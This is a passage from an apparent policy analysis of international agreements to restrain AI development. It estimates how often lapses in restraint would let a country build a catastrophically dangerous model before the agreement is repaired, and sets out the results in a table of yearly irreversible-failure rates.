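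A restoration rate of 20% may not be realistic. New START took effect 14 months after START I expired, but the United States stayed out of UNESCO for nearly 19 years. Restraint that holds 80% of the time is also not enough if somebody can build a dangerous system during the other 20%.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse. Four are reversible, including a refusal by states to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips. The other five are almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Deleting such a model wouldn't reassure a rival, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The files of a leading open model take up only about one terabyte, and ordinary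 training leaves copies on many machines.

Repair therefore helps only if it comes before somebody finishes such a model. If a dangerous system takes L years to build once restraint has lapsed, the chance that a lapse lasts that long is e^(−0.2L). Multiplying this by the 5% failure rate gives the yearly rate of irreversible failure while the agreement is working.

| Time needed to build a dangerous system | Lapses that last long enough | Rate of irreversible failure |
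|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 74% | 3.7% a year |
| 5 years | 37% | 1.8% a year |
| 10 years | 14% | 0.7% a year |

The 18 months in the first row is how long it takes, in the scenario Gan uses, to advance at full speed from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In that case, repair would prevent only about a quarter of failures from becoming irreversible.

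The ten-year case would require a much more drastic agreement. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke out might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their own draft agreement keeps the chips so that people can keep using today's AI. That makes it easier to accept but leaves much less time to repair a failure.
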